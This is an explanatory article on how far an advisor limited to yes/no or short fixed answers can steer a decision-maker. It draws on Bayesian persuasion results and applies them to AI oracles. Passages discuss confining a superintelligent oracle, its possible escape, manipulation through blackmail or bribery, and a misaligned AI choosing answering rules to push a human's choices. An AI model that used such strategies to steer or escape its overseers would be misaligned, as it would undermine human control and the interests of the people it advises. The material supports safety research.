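# How Much an Advisor Can Steer Decisions Through Restricted Answers

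## The advisor, the decision-maker and the restricted answer

A restricted answer is advice that the advisor has to pick from a set fixed beforehand, such as "yes" or "no", a name from a shortlist, or a number from 0 to 100. School grades, credit scores and referees' verdicts all take this form. Economists study such advice because the advisor often has a stake in what the listener does. Researchers in AI safety study it because a very capable AI system might be less dangerous if it could only answer questions, and less dangerous still if its answers had to be short. Researchers in both fields want to know how far an advisor limited in this way can steer someone else's decision.

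Suppose an official must approve or reject a building project but cannot tell whether it is sound. A computer system with far more data can, and she may ask it for a one-word answer. Here the system is the *advisor* and the official is the *decision-maker*. The *state* is the fact that matters for the decision and that the advisor knows better than she does, in this case whether the project is sound.

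The official knows from old files that about 20 in every 100 such projects are sound. Her *prior*, the probability she gives to a project being sound before she hears the answer, is therefore 0.2. Her *posterior* is the probability she gives after hearing it. If she thinks approving an unsound project is exactly as bad as rejecting a sound one, she approves when her posterior is at least 0.5, which is her *threshold*. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the usual convention is that she approves.) If she thought approving an unsound project was four times as bad as rejecting a sound one, her threshold would be 0.8.

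The *answer format* is the fixed set of answers the advisor may give. Here there are two, or three if silence is also allowed, since the official can draw conclusions from it. Information theory measures the size of a format in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers. An answer chosen from a format with k options carries at most log2(k) bits. That is one bit for "yes" or "no", about 6.7 for a whole number from 0 to 100, and about 20 for one name out of a million.

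What the format leaves open is when each word comes up. That is the job of the *answering rule*, the probabilities with which the advisor gives each answer in each state. Say the system answers "yes" for 90% of sound projects and for 10% of unsound ones, and the official knows this. Bayes' rule then gives her posterior after a "yes":

P(sound | "yes") = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

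This is above her threshold, so she approves. After a "no" the same arithmetic gives about 0.03, and she rejects. Out of 100 projects, she approves 26 and decides correctly on 90, compared with 80 if she rejected them all.

### Three measures of influence

Now the system uses the same two words but follows a different rule. A contractor built it and earns a fee for every project that goes ahead. It answers "yes" for every sound project and for one in four unsound projects. Out of 100 projects, 40 get a "yes", of which 20 are sound and 20 are unsound. The official knows the rule, so her posterior after a "yes" is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. That just reaches her threshold, so she approves all 40, whereas she would have approved none without the system.

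She is right just as often with the contractor's advice as without it, even though the advice raises her approvals from 0 to 40%. Without advice, she rejects every project and is right about the 80 unsound ones. With it, she is right about the 20 sound projects she approves and the 60 unsound ones she rejects, which again makes 80.

"Influence" can therefore refer to at least three quantities. The first is the change in how often the decision-maker takes a given action, which is 40 percentage points here. The second is the advisor's gain. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) defines this as the advisor's expected payoff under an answering rule minus its expected payoff when the decision-maker gets no information. The contractor's gain is 40 fees per 100 projects. The third is the decision-maker's loss, which is her expected payoff without the advice minus her expected payoff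 with it. Her loss here is zero.

| What the system does | Approvals per 100 | Correct decisions per 100 | Official's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Answers "yes" for 90% of sound, 10% of unsound | 26 | 90 | −10 (a benefit) |
| Answers "yes" for sound projects only | 20 | 100 | −20 (a benefit) |
| Answers "yes" for all sound, 25% of unsound | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes", while the official believes in the 90%/10% rule | 100 | 20 | 60 |

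The contractor's gain rises with the number in the approvals column only because every project pays the same fee. A faulty system could produce the same 40 approvals without anyone profiting, and a contractor with one very large project could earn a very large sum from a single "yes".

The zero in the fourth row is measured against having no advice. Compared with a system that always answered truthfully, the official makes 20 fewer correct decisions. The measure also counts only her own stakes, on her own scale. She may be indifferent between 40 approvals and none, but the people who will live beside the 20 unsound projects probably care which she chooses.

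The official suffers a real loss only in the last row, where she is wrong about the rule. An official who knows the rule and reasons correctly can always disregard the answer, so she cannot expect to end up worse off for having heard it. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that where persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be the reason.

Outside a worked example, even the change in decisions is hard to measure. In early 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, reviewed grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, gave the grant descriptions to ChatGPT. The American Council of Learned Societies, which sued over the cuts, has published his prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The reply had to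 begin with "Yes." or "No." and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants and DOGE kept 42.

The number of grants ChatGPT flagged, 1,057, is a poor measure of its influence because other factors also affected the terminations. ChatGPT left 106 grants unflagged, but only 42 of the whole set survived, so at least 64 unflagged grants were terminated. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, put the total at more than 1,400 terminated grants, so more than 230 of them must have come from outside the 1,163 that ChatGPT screened. The agency's acting chairman wrote to Fox that DOGE also wanted to cancel projects to reduce the deficit, and the Miami Herald reported that ChatGPT's results went into a spreadsheet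 with recommendations from the agency's own staff. ABC News, in *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), reported that the judge blocked the terminations. These records do not show how many of the flagged grants would have survived if nobody had asked ChatGPT, which we would need to know to measure its influence.

### Where the question came from

Economic work on the subject began with conflicts of interest. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare trace it to Thomas Schelling, who noted in 1960 that unbacked talk works differently between parties with common interests and parties with opposed ones. The cases in between prompted Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which models a better-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. The sender chooses a message after learning the state and isn't bound by any rule,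 which economists call *cheap talk*. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The answers are coarse because the two parties want different things, not because anyone has restricted them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow gave the sender more power through *commitment*, meaning that it is bound to an answering rule the receiver knows. *Bayesian persuasion* is the theory of how such an advisor chooses its rule to influence a rational decision-maker. In their example, a prosecutor designs an investigation for a judge who starts out 30% sure of guilt, and the conviction rate rises from zero to 60%. One can work out from their numbers that the judge is right 70% of the time with or without the investigation, so the official's zero loss is not peculiar to the figures chosen above.

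The other line of work began with a worry about AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the "Oracle AI", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to Nick Bostrom. The hope was that a system far more intelligent than people could do little harm if it could only answer questions, but the three found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An obvious one is that people act on the answers. Later writers therefore proposed restricting the answers as well. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists limiting the system to "yes / no" questions among the possible controls, along with resetting it after each question so that it cannot manipulate users over a long series of answers.

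In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned the idea into a design called the low-bandwidth oracle, which selects its answer from a list that its users have judged safe. They assumed that the advisor is arbitrarily intelligent and would get the largest possible reward for escaping its confinement. A one-word format looks like a strong defense against escape, because it is hard to see how a bare "yes" could get the advisor released.

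But escape is a narrower danger than steering. One of their examples is an oracle that picks which research project to fund, and Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) describes it picking among a million projects on AI safety. Such an oracle might decide where the money goes without ever coming close to escaping. Economists have precise results about steering, but these usually assume a rational listener, and a person worried about superhuman manipulation would be reluctant to accept that assumption.

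Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, connects the two concerns by asking what limits the power a person loses to an advisor that can only talk. Oberman grants the common-sense answer, that one is always free to ignore advice, for a single exchange, but argues that safety has to hold over a relationship in which a person may come to follow more and more of the advisor's recommendations.

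Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 work as agents rather than oracles. They use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so their answers are restricted only if a developer or user chooses to restrict them, as Fox did with his prompt. People seem willing to hand a decision over to a machine. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants discussed an upcoming personal decision with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human. They asked the partner to make the decision in 13.9% of messages under the AI label and 8.1% under the human label. Because these were open conversations, the experiment doesn't show how much a verdict alone can steer people.

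### What a narrow format removes and what it leaves

Armstrong and O'Rourke list social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery among the means an unrestricted oracle might use to get its way. All of these need sentences. Blackmail, for instance, requires a threat and a demand, and the answer "no" cannot contain either. An advisor restricted to such answers also cannot tell a persuasive anecdote, adopt a warm or urgent tone, or propose a third option that the official had not considered.

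The advisor still chooses which answer to give in each case, and that may be all it needs to steer a rational decision-maker. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a committed advisor can achieve any expected payoff available through unrestricted messages by using bare recommendations, one for each available action. The official has two actions, so limiting the contractor's system to a single word instead of a forty-page report would not reduce the contractor's expected payoff, as long as she knows the rule the system uses to choose its answer and reasons correctly. The restriction limits the advisor's influence when that influence works through her weaknesses, or when she has more options than the advisor has words.

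It also deprives the official of reasons, which can mislead but can be checked. One grant ChatGPT flagged was to replace the heating and air conditioning of the High Point Museum in North Carolina. The explanation, which Rogelberg quotes, was that better preservation fitted "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". Anyone who read this could see how weak the case was, whereas a bare "Yes." would have looked the same as a well-founded one. The Miami Herald adds that the employee who ran the prompts testified that he had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term, which means he was acting on answers without knowing the answering rule.

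Some limits on the advisor hold even when the official is ignorant in that way. If she does one thing on hearing "yes" and another on hearing "no", then on any single project the advisor can only choose between those two reactions, however clever it is and however badly she reasons. The format alone guarantees this limit, but the most she can lose also depends on what she knows. With the same two possible answers, that maximum was zero when she knew the rule the system was following and 60 wrong decisions in 100 when she trusted a rule it was not following. Which limits does a narrow format guarantee by itself, and which depend on what the decision-maker knows, what the advisor stands to gain, or how many times she asks?

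## What one yes-or-no answer can do when its rule is known

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge must convict or acquit. Her payoff is 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so her threshold for convicting is a 0.5 probability of guilt. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. This investigation is his answering rule, and he is committed to it because the law requires him to report the full outcome.

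Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100, because a 0.3 probability of guilt is below her threshold. With a perfectly accurate investigation, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can double that with his best investigation, which returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones. That makes 60 "guilty" results, of which 30 are correct. After each one, the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, which meets her threshold, so she convicts all 60. She does this even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

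He can't get more convictions by flagging more innocent defendants. If he flagged half of them, 65 results would read "guilty" and only 30 would be right, so her posterior would be 0.46 and she would acquit everyone. Clearing a guilty defendant wouldn't help him either. He would lose that conviction and an innocent defendant's as well, because he can flag only as many innocent defendants as guilty ones.

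### The ceiling

The same reasoning gives a limit for any decision between acting and not acting. Call the prior p, the threshold T, and the probability that the decision-maker ends up acting q. Whatever rule the advisor uses, her posteriors have to average out to her prior. In the example, 60% of cases lead to a posterior of 0.5 and 40% to a posterior of 0, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Whenever she acts her posterior is at least T, and otherwise it is at least 0. So

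p ≥ q × T + (1 − q) × 0, which means q ≤ p/T.

The advisor reaches this ceiling by answering "yes" in every case that truly favors the action and in a fraction p(1 − T) / (T(1 − p)) of the others. (If p is already at or above T, she acts without being told anything, and an advisor who wants her to act does best to stay silent.)

| Prior p | Threshold T | Most often she acts (p/T) | "Yes" rate in the wrong cases |
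|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 33% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.0002% | 0.0001% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10% | 9.9% |

A truthful advisor would get her to act with probability p, and a manipulative one can multiply that probability by at most 1/T, which is a factor of two when her threshold T is 0.5. For example, if she thinks there is a one in a million chance that an action is right, and needs even odds before she takes it, no advisor can get her to take it with a probability above two in a million. This limit holds however intelligent the advisor is, because the derivation doesn't depend on the advisor's abilities.

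A small prior protects her only if the threshold isn't small too. The last row could describe a building manager who thinks there is a gas leak on one day in a thousand and who evacuates whenever the chance of a leak reaches 1%. An advisor could empty that building on one day in ten, a hundred times as often as there is a leak. Each evacuation would be reasonable given what the manager knew.

To reach the ceiling, the advisor also has to know the threshold. Suppose half of all judges convict at 0.5 and half only at 0.6, and the prosecutor cannot tell them apart. If he aims at 0.5, the stricter judges never convict and his overall rate is 30%. He therefore aims at 0.6, and all the judges convict in 0.3/0.6 = 50% of cases. The more lenient judges are then right 80% of the time instead of 70%, because his evidence is stronger than they require.

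Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples of advisors who are bound to a rule. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. Schools choose coarse grading policies, and researchers must register the designs of drug trials before they gather any data. Without commitment, the prosecutor in the example would say "guilty" about everyone, so the judge would learn nothing and go back to convicting no one. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an advisor gains at least as much with commitment as in any other form of communication with the same rational listener. The ceiling of p/T therefore also holds for advisors who are free to say what they like, as long as the listener interprets their answers correctly.

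### Why two answers are enough

Suppose the prosecutor's laboratory reports one of three results instead of two. It reports a "strong match" for 20 guilty and 5 innocent defendants, a "partial match" for 10 guilty and 10 innocent, and "no match" for the other 55, who are all innocent. The judge's posterior probabilities of guilt are 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so she convicts the 45 defendants with either kind of match. If the laboratory instead reports both kinds of match as "guilty", her posterior after that report is 30/45, or about 0.67, and she convicts the same 45 people.

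This works for any number of results and a report of any length. Every message after which she would act can be replaced with "yes". Her posterior after "yes" is an average of her posteriors after those messages, which are all at least T, so it is also at least T and she still acts. The other messages can be replaced with "no" in the same way. This is why the contractor in the previous section lost no influence by being limited to a one-word answer.

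The merged version also shows that a strong match from the three-grade laboratory, with its posterior of 0.8, makes the judge more certain of guilt than a conviction requires. The prosecutor could have used that excess certainty to get 15 more innocent defendants convicted, bringing his total to 60 convictions.

The number of bits the prosecutor conveys is a misleading measure of his influence. Before the investigation, the judge's uncertainty about guilt is about 0.88 bits, and a perfectly accurate "guilty" or "innocent" removes all of it. The rule that best serves the prosecutor removes only about 0.28 bits, yet it produces twice as many convictions.

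### Why the judge cannot expect to lose

Without the investigation, the judge is right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is still right about 70, because she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones. She gains nothing because the prosecutor designed the rule skillfully, and a clumsier rule would have helped her. As long as she knows the rule and interprets its answers correctly, no rule can leave her worse off on average.

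A yes-or-no answer whose rule is known is always at least as useful as silence. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proves that if one can imitate the results of experiment B by randomly scrambling the results of experiment A, then A is at least as useful as B for every decision. Silence is the extreme case of scrambling, since anyone can imitate it by ignoring the answer.

There is also a more direct proof. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the version that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and traces the idea back to the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson around 1930. For each answer and each action, multiply the probability of the answer by the expected payoff of taking the action after hearing it. For the judge this gives:

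| Answer | Convict | Acquit |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" (60% of cases) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Innocent" (40% of cases) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A judge who ignores the answer must choose one column and gets its total, which is at most 0.7. A judge who uses the answer can choose the larger number in each row, which gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Choosing row by row can't be worse, because she can still pick the same column every time. It isn't better here because no other verdict is better than acquitting after either answer.

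The investigation changes the kind of mistake the judge makes, not the number. Without it, 30 guilty people go free, whereas with it she convicts every guilty person and 30 innocent ones. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two states, sources of information can be compared using these two kinds of error alone. The judge in the example weighs them equally, so she doesn't mind swapping one for the other.

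Skyrms sets out the conditions for this guarantee in *The Value of Knowledge*. The information has to be free, and getting it must not change the facts. His counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, using it up. The decision-maker must also be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. If she follows some other rule of thumb, *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) notes, Blackwell's theorem doesn't guarantee that better information won't hurt her. Even when the conditions are met, the guarantee holds only on average. Thirty of the judge's verdicts are wrong because she listened, and she can't tell which ones.

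### People whom the guarantee leaves out

The judge is no better or worse off, but an innocent defendant's chance of conviction rises from 0 to 43%, and a guilty defendant's rises from 0 to 100%.

Doval and Smolin (2021), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, study how scores, ratings and recommendations affect the people they describe. In one of their examples, an online marketplace can tell a seller whether a customer is a high or low type. Each customer values the product at 1, 2 or 3. Three in five high types value it at 3, three in five low types value it at 1, and the rest of each type are split evenly between the other two values. Low types make up 60% of customers. A seller who knows only this charges 2, which gives high types an average surplus of 0.6 and low types 0.2. If the marketplace reveals the type, the seller charges high types 3 and low types 1. The low types' average surplus rises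 to 0.6, while the high types' falls to zero. The seller can't expect to lose from learning the type, so the information harms only the high types.

The harm can also reach people whom the information isn't about. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, models a firm that discloses data about one customer to a later seller. The seller then changes its beliefs about similar customers and sets new prices for them, even if they never dealt with the firm. The effect is largest for customers whom the disclosure moves just past the pricing threshold. As with the judge, a slight change in belief makes no difference unless it crosses the threshold and changes the decision.

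A decision-maker who does care about outsiders can protect them by raising her threshold. If the judge thought a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, her threshold would be 10/11, or about 0.91. Under the prosecutor's best rule, she would then convict 33 of every 100 defendants, as in the table above, and 3 of those convicted would be innocent, down from 30.

### An AI that prefers the same answer to every question

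So far the advisor has faced one decision at a time, and its best strategy left the decision-maker with no benefit. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a human can still benefit when a misaligned AI advises on several related facts together. In their model the state is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1. A human guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the true string and scores a point for each bit the human guesses as 1, whether or not the guess is correct. It commits to an answering rule that the human knows. For example, the official from the previous section might have n projects to review. A project's bit is 1 if the project is sound, guessing 1 means approving it, and the AI's developer earns the same fee for each approval. When n = 1, this is the prosecutor's problem.

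Let R₀ be the human's expected score without advice, and let R be her expected score when the AI uses a rule that is optimal for itself. If several rules are equally good for the AI, they use the one that is best for the human. They prove that R is at most 3/2 times R₀. In the proof, let pᵢ be the prior probability that bit i is 1, P the sum of all the pᵢ, and S the AI's expected score.

1. *The two scores compete.* If a bit is truly 0, a guess of 1 gives the AI a point and a guess of 0 gives the human a point, so together they get exactly one. If it is truly 1, they get two points or none. Adding up over all the bits, R + S ≤ n + P.

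2. *The AI has a ceiling.* The human guesses 1 when her posterior is at least 0.5, so by the p/T rule the AI can get bit i guessed as 1 with probability at most 2pᵢ, or 1 if that is smaller. Call the sum of these ceilings M. Working through the cases pᵢ above and below 0.5 shows that R₀ = n + P − M.

3. *The AI can always get at least halfway from P to M.* It draws a decoy string at random from the prior and shows the human the true string and the decoy, without telling her which is which. She considers both equally likely. If either string has a 1 in some position, the chance that the true bit is 1 is at least 0.5, and she guesses 1. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)² = 2pᵢ − pᵢ², which is never less than the midpoint between pᵢ and its ceiling. Hence S ≥ (M + P)/2 for the AI's best rule, which must do at least as well as the decoy trick.

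4. *Combine them.* From steps 1 and 3, R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2 = n − (M − P)/2. By step 2, M − P = n − R₀, and so R ≤ (n + R₀)/2. Because guessing from the prior gets at least half the bits right, n is at most 2R₀, and the bound becomes R ≤ 3R₀/2.

The intermediate result, (n + R₀)/2, is easier to interpret than the ratio. The human expects to make n − R₀ mistakes without advice, and the misaligned AI's advice removes at most half of them, whereas fully honest advice would remove them all.

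Often the human gains nothing from the AI's advice. If the bits are independent, the AI can use the prosecutor's trick on each bit separately and reach every ceiling at once. Then S = M, and by step 1 the human gets no more than R₀. Yachbes and Tardos show that the human can gain only a little when the bits are nearly independent.

Correlation between bits can help the human because an answer that leaves one bit in doubt may reveal another. In one constructed case with six bits, only six strings are possible. One has probability 0.3, two have 0.2 each and three have 0.1 each. Without advice, the human expects to guess 3.1 bits correctly. If the AI could reach its ceiling on every bit, it would get her to guess 1 on 5.8 bits on average, but the correlations limit it to 5. Among the rules that achieve this 5, the best one for the human raises her expected number of correct guesses by the 0.8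 the AI loses. This brings her to 3.9, an improvement by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26.

One of the recommendations under that rule is 100111, which the AI gives sometimes when the truth is 100101 and sometimes when it is 100110. The human can't tell which of the last two bits is 1, so she guesses 1 for both, as the AI prefers. But she now knows the first four bits for certain, including two zeros. The AI doesn't need to tell her this to get its 5. If it said nothing, she would guess 1 for the five bits with exactly even odds and 0 for the third, which has a 40% chance of being 1. The AI would still get its 5, but she would be back at 3.1. Her gain therefore depends on the AI choosing the rule that is best for her among those that are equally good for it.

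The exact limit is still open, somewhere between 39/31 and 3/2, and it bounds only how much the advice can help. Blackwell's theorem already protects a human who knows the rule from harm, by guaranteeing her an expected score of at least R₀. If she is wrong about the rule, she loses that guarantee, and the limit on her gains doesn't prevent her score from falling below R₀.

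## How influence grows with the number of permitted answers

One word was enough for the prosecutor because the judge had only two verdicts to choose from. Many decisions offer more options, and a short format can then leave the advisor worse off. Aybas and Turkel (2021) aim to measure this loss in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*. Their model has n possible states and m possible actions, and an advisor with commitment who may give only k different answers. The limit can matter only when k is smaller than both n and m.

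The condition on actions follows from the earlier result that an advisor needs only bare recommendations, one for each action. The condition on states is less obvious. Suppose a doctor has 50 drugs to choose from but is unsure only whether an infection is bacterial or viral. An advisor with two permitted answers can steer her as well as an advisor with 50.

### Drawing the advisor's best rule

A graph can show the prosecutor's payoff at each posterior probability of guilt the judge might hold, from 0 to 1. It is a single step, with height 0 below a posterior of 0.5 and height 1 from there on. An answering rule picks out one point on the graph for each answer. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the posteriors average to the prior, and the heights average to the prosecutor's expected payoff. With two answers, the expected payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the straight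 line between the two points. The best line runs from the bottom left corner to the top of the step at 0.5. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the 60% conviction rate from before.

The lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph gives the best payoff for every prior. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph, rising in a straight line to the edge of the step and then running flat. Economists call finding this curve *concavification*. The doctor's beliefs also fit on one axis, because she tracks only one probability. Her 50 drugs may add many steps to the graph, but two endpoints determine each straight stretch of the curve, so two answers are always enough.

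With three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the advisor's payoffs form a landscape above it. The string becomes a sheet stretched over the landscape. At most three points hold up the sheet above any given prior, so three answers are enough. An advisor with only two answers is limited to a straight pole that rests on two points of the landscape and passes over the prior. Aybas and Turkel call the general version, with at most k points of support, *k-concavification*.

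In one of their examples, a politician shows ads to voters. A voter doesn't know how the politician's views compare with her own. Her prior is 65% that they are opposed, 10% that they match weakly and 25% that they match strongly. She donates if she is at least two-thirds sure of a strong match, and clicks on the ad if she is at least two-thirds sure of a weak one. Otherwise she ignores the ad or hides it. The politician values clicks and donations equally and gets nothing from the other responses.

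With three different ads, the politician can aim one at weak matches and one at strong matches, and also show each to just enough opposed voters to lower a recipient's posterior to two-thirds. The chance of a click or a donation is then 15% + 37.5% = 52.5%. With two ads, it falls to 37.5%.

The June 2026 version of the paper describes the restricted problem as "compress, then concavify". A pole lies above a single line across the triangle, so an advisor with two answers effectively chooses a line through the prior and then solves an ordinary two-state problem along it, with the ends of the line acting as the two states. In the example, the politician can choose the line between "opposed" and "not opposed", where "not opposed" is a fixed blend of weak and strong matches. The voter's belief can move along this line, but she can't learn anything about weak versus strong. With k answers, the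 line becomes a flat slice of the belief space with k − 1 dimensions. The advisor must therefore choose which distinctions the decision-maker can learn about, and then persuades her as usual within those.

### What one more answer can add

Let V(k) be the advisor's best expected payoff with k answers. Aybas and Turkel measure it on a scale where zero is the worst payoff that any belief of the decision-maker could give the advisor. Their theorem says that for k of 2 or more,

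V(k + 1) − V(k) ≤ 2/(k − 1) × V(k).

Going from two permitted answers to three can therefore increase what the advisor gets by at most 200%. Going from three to four can increase it by at most 100%, and going from ten to eleven by at most 22%.

The proof starts from the advisor's best rule with k + 1 answers and arranges the answers in a circle. The advisor can use one fewer answer by merging two neighbors, giving a single answer whenever it would have given either of them. The decision-maker's posterior after the merged answer is an average of the two old posteriors. This average may fall short of every threshold, so the merged answer may earn the advisor nothing, but it can't earn less than zero. The other k − 1 answers earn what they did before.

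Of the k + 1 possible mergers of neighboring answers, k − 1 leave any given answer intact. The advisor therefore keeps at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of its payoff on average, and the best merger is at least as good as the average one. So V(k) is at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) times V(k + 1), which rearranges into the theorem. With three answers, for instance, the advisor can keep the most valuable one and merge the other two, which preserves at least a third of the payoff.

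A percentage means little unless the report specifies which payoff counts as zero. An advisor who collects a large fixed fee whatever happens would seem to lose almost nothing, in percentage terms, from any restriction. V(k) can also include payoffs that the advisor would have received by staying silent, so it equals the advisor's gain, as defined earlier, only when silence earns zero.

Applying the theorem repeatedly shows that an advisor with k answers keeps at least k(k − 1)/(m(m − 1)) of what it could get with m answers. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, prove a stronger result for symmetric problems, where the decision-maker has no prior reason to distinguish between her options. If m is the number of options in such a problem, the advisor keeps at least k/m of what it could get with m answers.

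| Answers allowed (k) | Compared with (m) | Share kept, at least | Share kept in symmetric problems, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 3.6% | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 50 | 100 | 25% | 50% |
| 90 | 100 | 81% | 90% |

The 0.02% in this table is a lower bound. With two permitted answers, the advisor keeps at least that share of its payoff, and the bound doesn't rule out the advisor keeping all of it. The table is therefore easy to misread as evidence that a narrow format keeps an advisor harmless. Showing that it does would require a low upper bound, which neither result provides.

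In some problems, limiting an advisor to a few answers removes nearly all of its influence. Suppose a shop sells 100 products, exactly one of which suits a given customer, and earns money only if she buys that one. If the shop can give only k different answers, she can respond in at most k different ways, so she finds the right product at most k% of the time, no matter how the shop uses its answers. This matches the k/m floor exactly, so nobody can improve that floor. But the shop and the customer want the same outcome, so the restriction hurts both equally.

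### Eight possible faults and a threshold of 80%

Aybas and Turkel get exact values for what they call belief-threshold games. In these games, the decision-maker has one matching action for each state and takes it only if she is sure enough of that state. Otherwise she takes a default action, which leads to the worst outcome for the advisor.

For example, suppose a technician has a broken pump with eight parts. Exactly one part is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. She replaces a part if she is at least 80% sure that it's faulty, and otherwise leaves the pump alone. The advisor knows which part is faulty and earns the same commission on every part sold.

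With two answers, the advisor can say "replace part 1" or "leave it". It can get part 1 replaced in at most about 16% of all pumps (0.125/0.8), by the p/T ceiling from the previous section. Each further answer lets it do the same with another part. With k answers, one of which is "leave it", the technician replaces a part with probability at most (k − 1)/6.4.

| Answers allowed | Chance that she replaces a part | Added by the last answer |
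|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern breaks at seven answers because the advisor no longer needs "leave it". With only six answers, the advisor could use all of them to recommend parts, but a technician who followed every recommendation would be right at most six times in eight, or 75%. At least one recommendation would fall below her threshold, and she would ignore it. With seven recommendations, she can be right seven times in eight, or 87.5%. The advisor spreads the cases in which the eighth part is faulty evenly over the seven answers, so she follows every one. Aybas and Turkel call this a "last-mile" gain. An eighth answer adds nothing, so a format can have fewer answers than there are states and actions and still not restrict the advisor.

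These numbers agree with the theorem. Since V(k) is (k − 1)/6.4 up to six answers, the theorem's limit of 2/(k − 1) × V(k) comes to 2/6.4, or about 0.31, at every step from the third answer to the seventh. The ordinary steps are half of that and the last one is 70% of it. (Two answers get the advisor 16% of what eight would, which is less than the 25% in the table for symmetric problems. That result doesn't apply here, because the technician has a reason to treat leaving the pump alone differently from replacing any of the parts.)

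A third answer can triple the advisor's influence, which is the most the theorem allows. Suppose three of the parts each have a 26.7% chance of being faulty and the other five share the remaining 20%. With two answers, the advisor gets a part replaced in 0.267/0.8, or one-third, of pumps. With three answers, it can recommend the three likely parts, which together account for 80% of faults, and the technician replaces a part in every pump.

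An advisor with two answers can also do much better than 16%. If part 1 causes 60% of faults and part 2 causes 20%, the answers "replace part 1" and "replace part 2" are enough to get a part replaced in every pump. The advisor's success rate rises from 16% to 100% only because the technician's prior has changed; the one-bit format and her threshold are the same as before. To judge how much influence she is exposed to, she therefore needs to consider which states she already thinks likely and how sure she needs to be, as well as the number of permitted answers.

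### Grades on a continuous scale

Product quality and students' ability vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states. A guarantee that shrinks as the number of answers needed for full influence grows is then useless. *Public Signaling in Markets with Information Asymmetry* (2025) suggests that a better proof would not always help. It models a reviewer who wants as many people as possible to buy a product and publishes one rating for all of them. Buyers differ in how much they care about quality, so a finer scale can always persuade a few more to buy. No fixed number of ratings guarantees the reviewer any fixed share of the best possible sales. Under a mild technical condition, however, two ratings do guarantee such a share, and in simulations a small number of ratings did fairly well on average.

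If the advisor benefits from more precise beliefs, a few permitted answers can achieve most of what unlimited answers would. Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2024) show in *Coarse Information Design* that such an advisor should divide the range of possible states into consecutive intervals and report which one contains the state. The intervals should be narrowest where the state is most likely to fall and where precise information is worth most. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both parties want to minimize the expected squared error of the decision-maker's estimate. With k permitted answers, the best intervals are equal in width and reduce that error to 1/k² of its level without advice. Two answers remove 75% of the error, and ten remove 99%.

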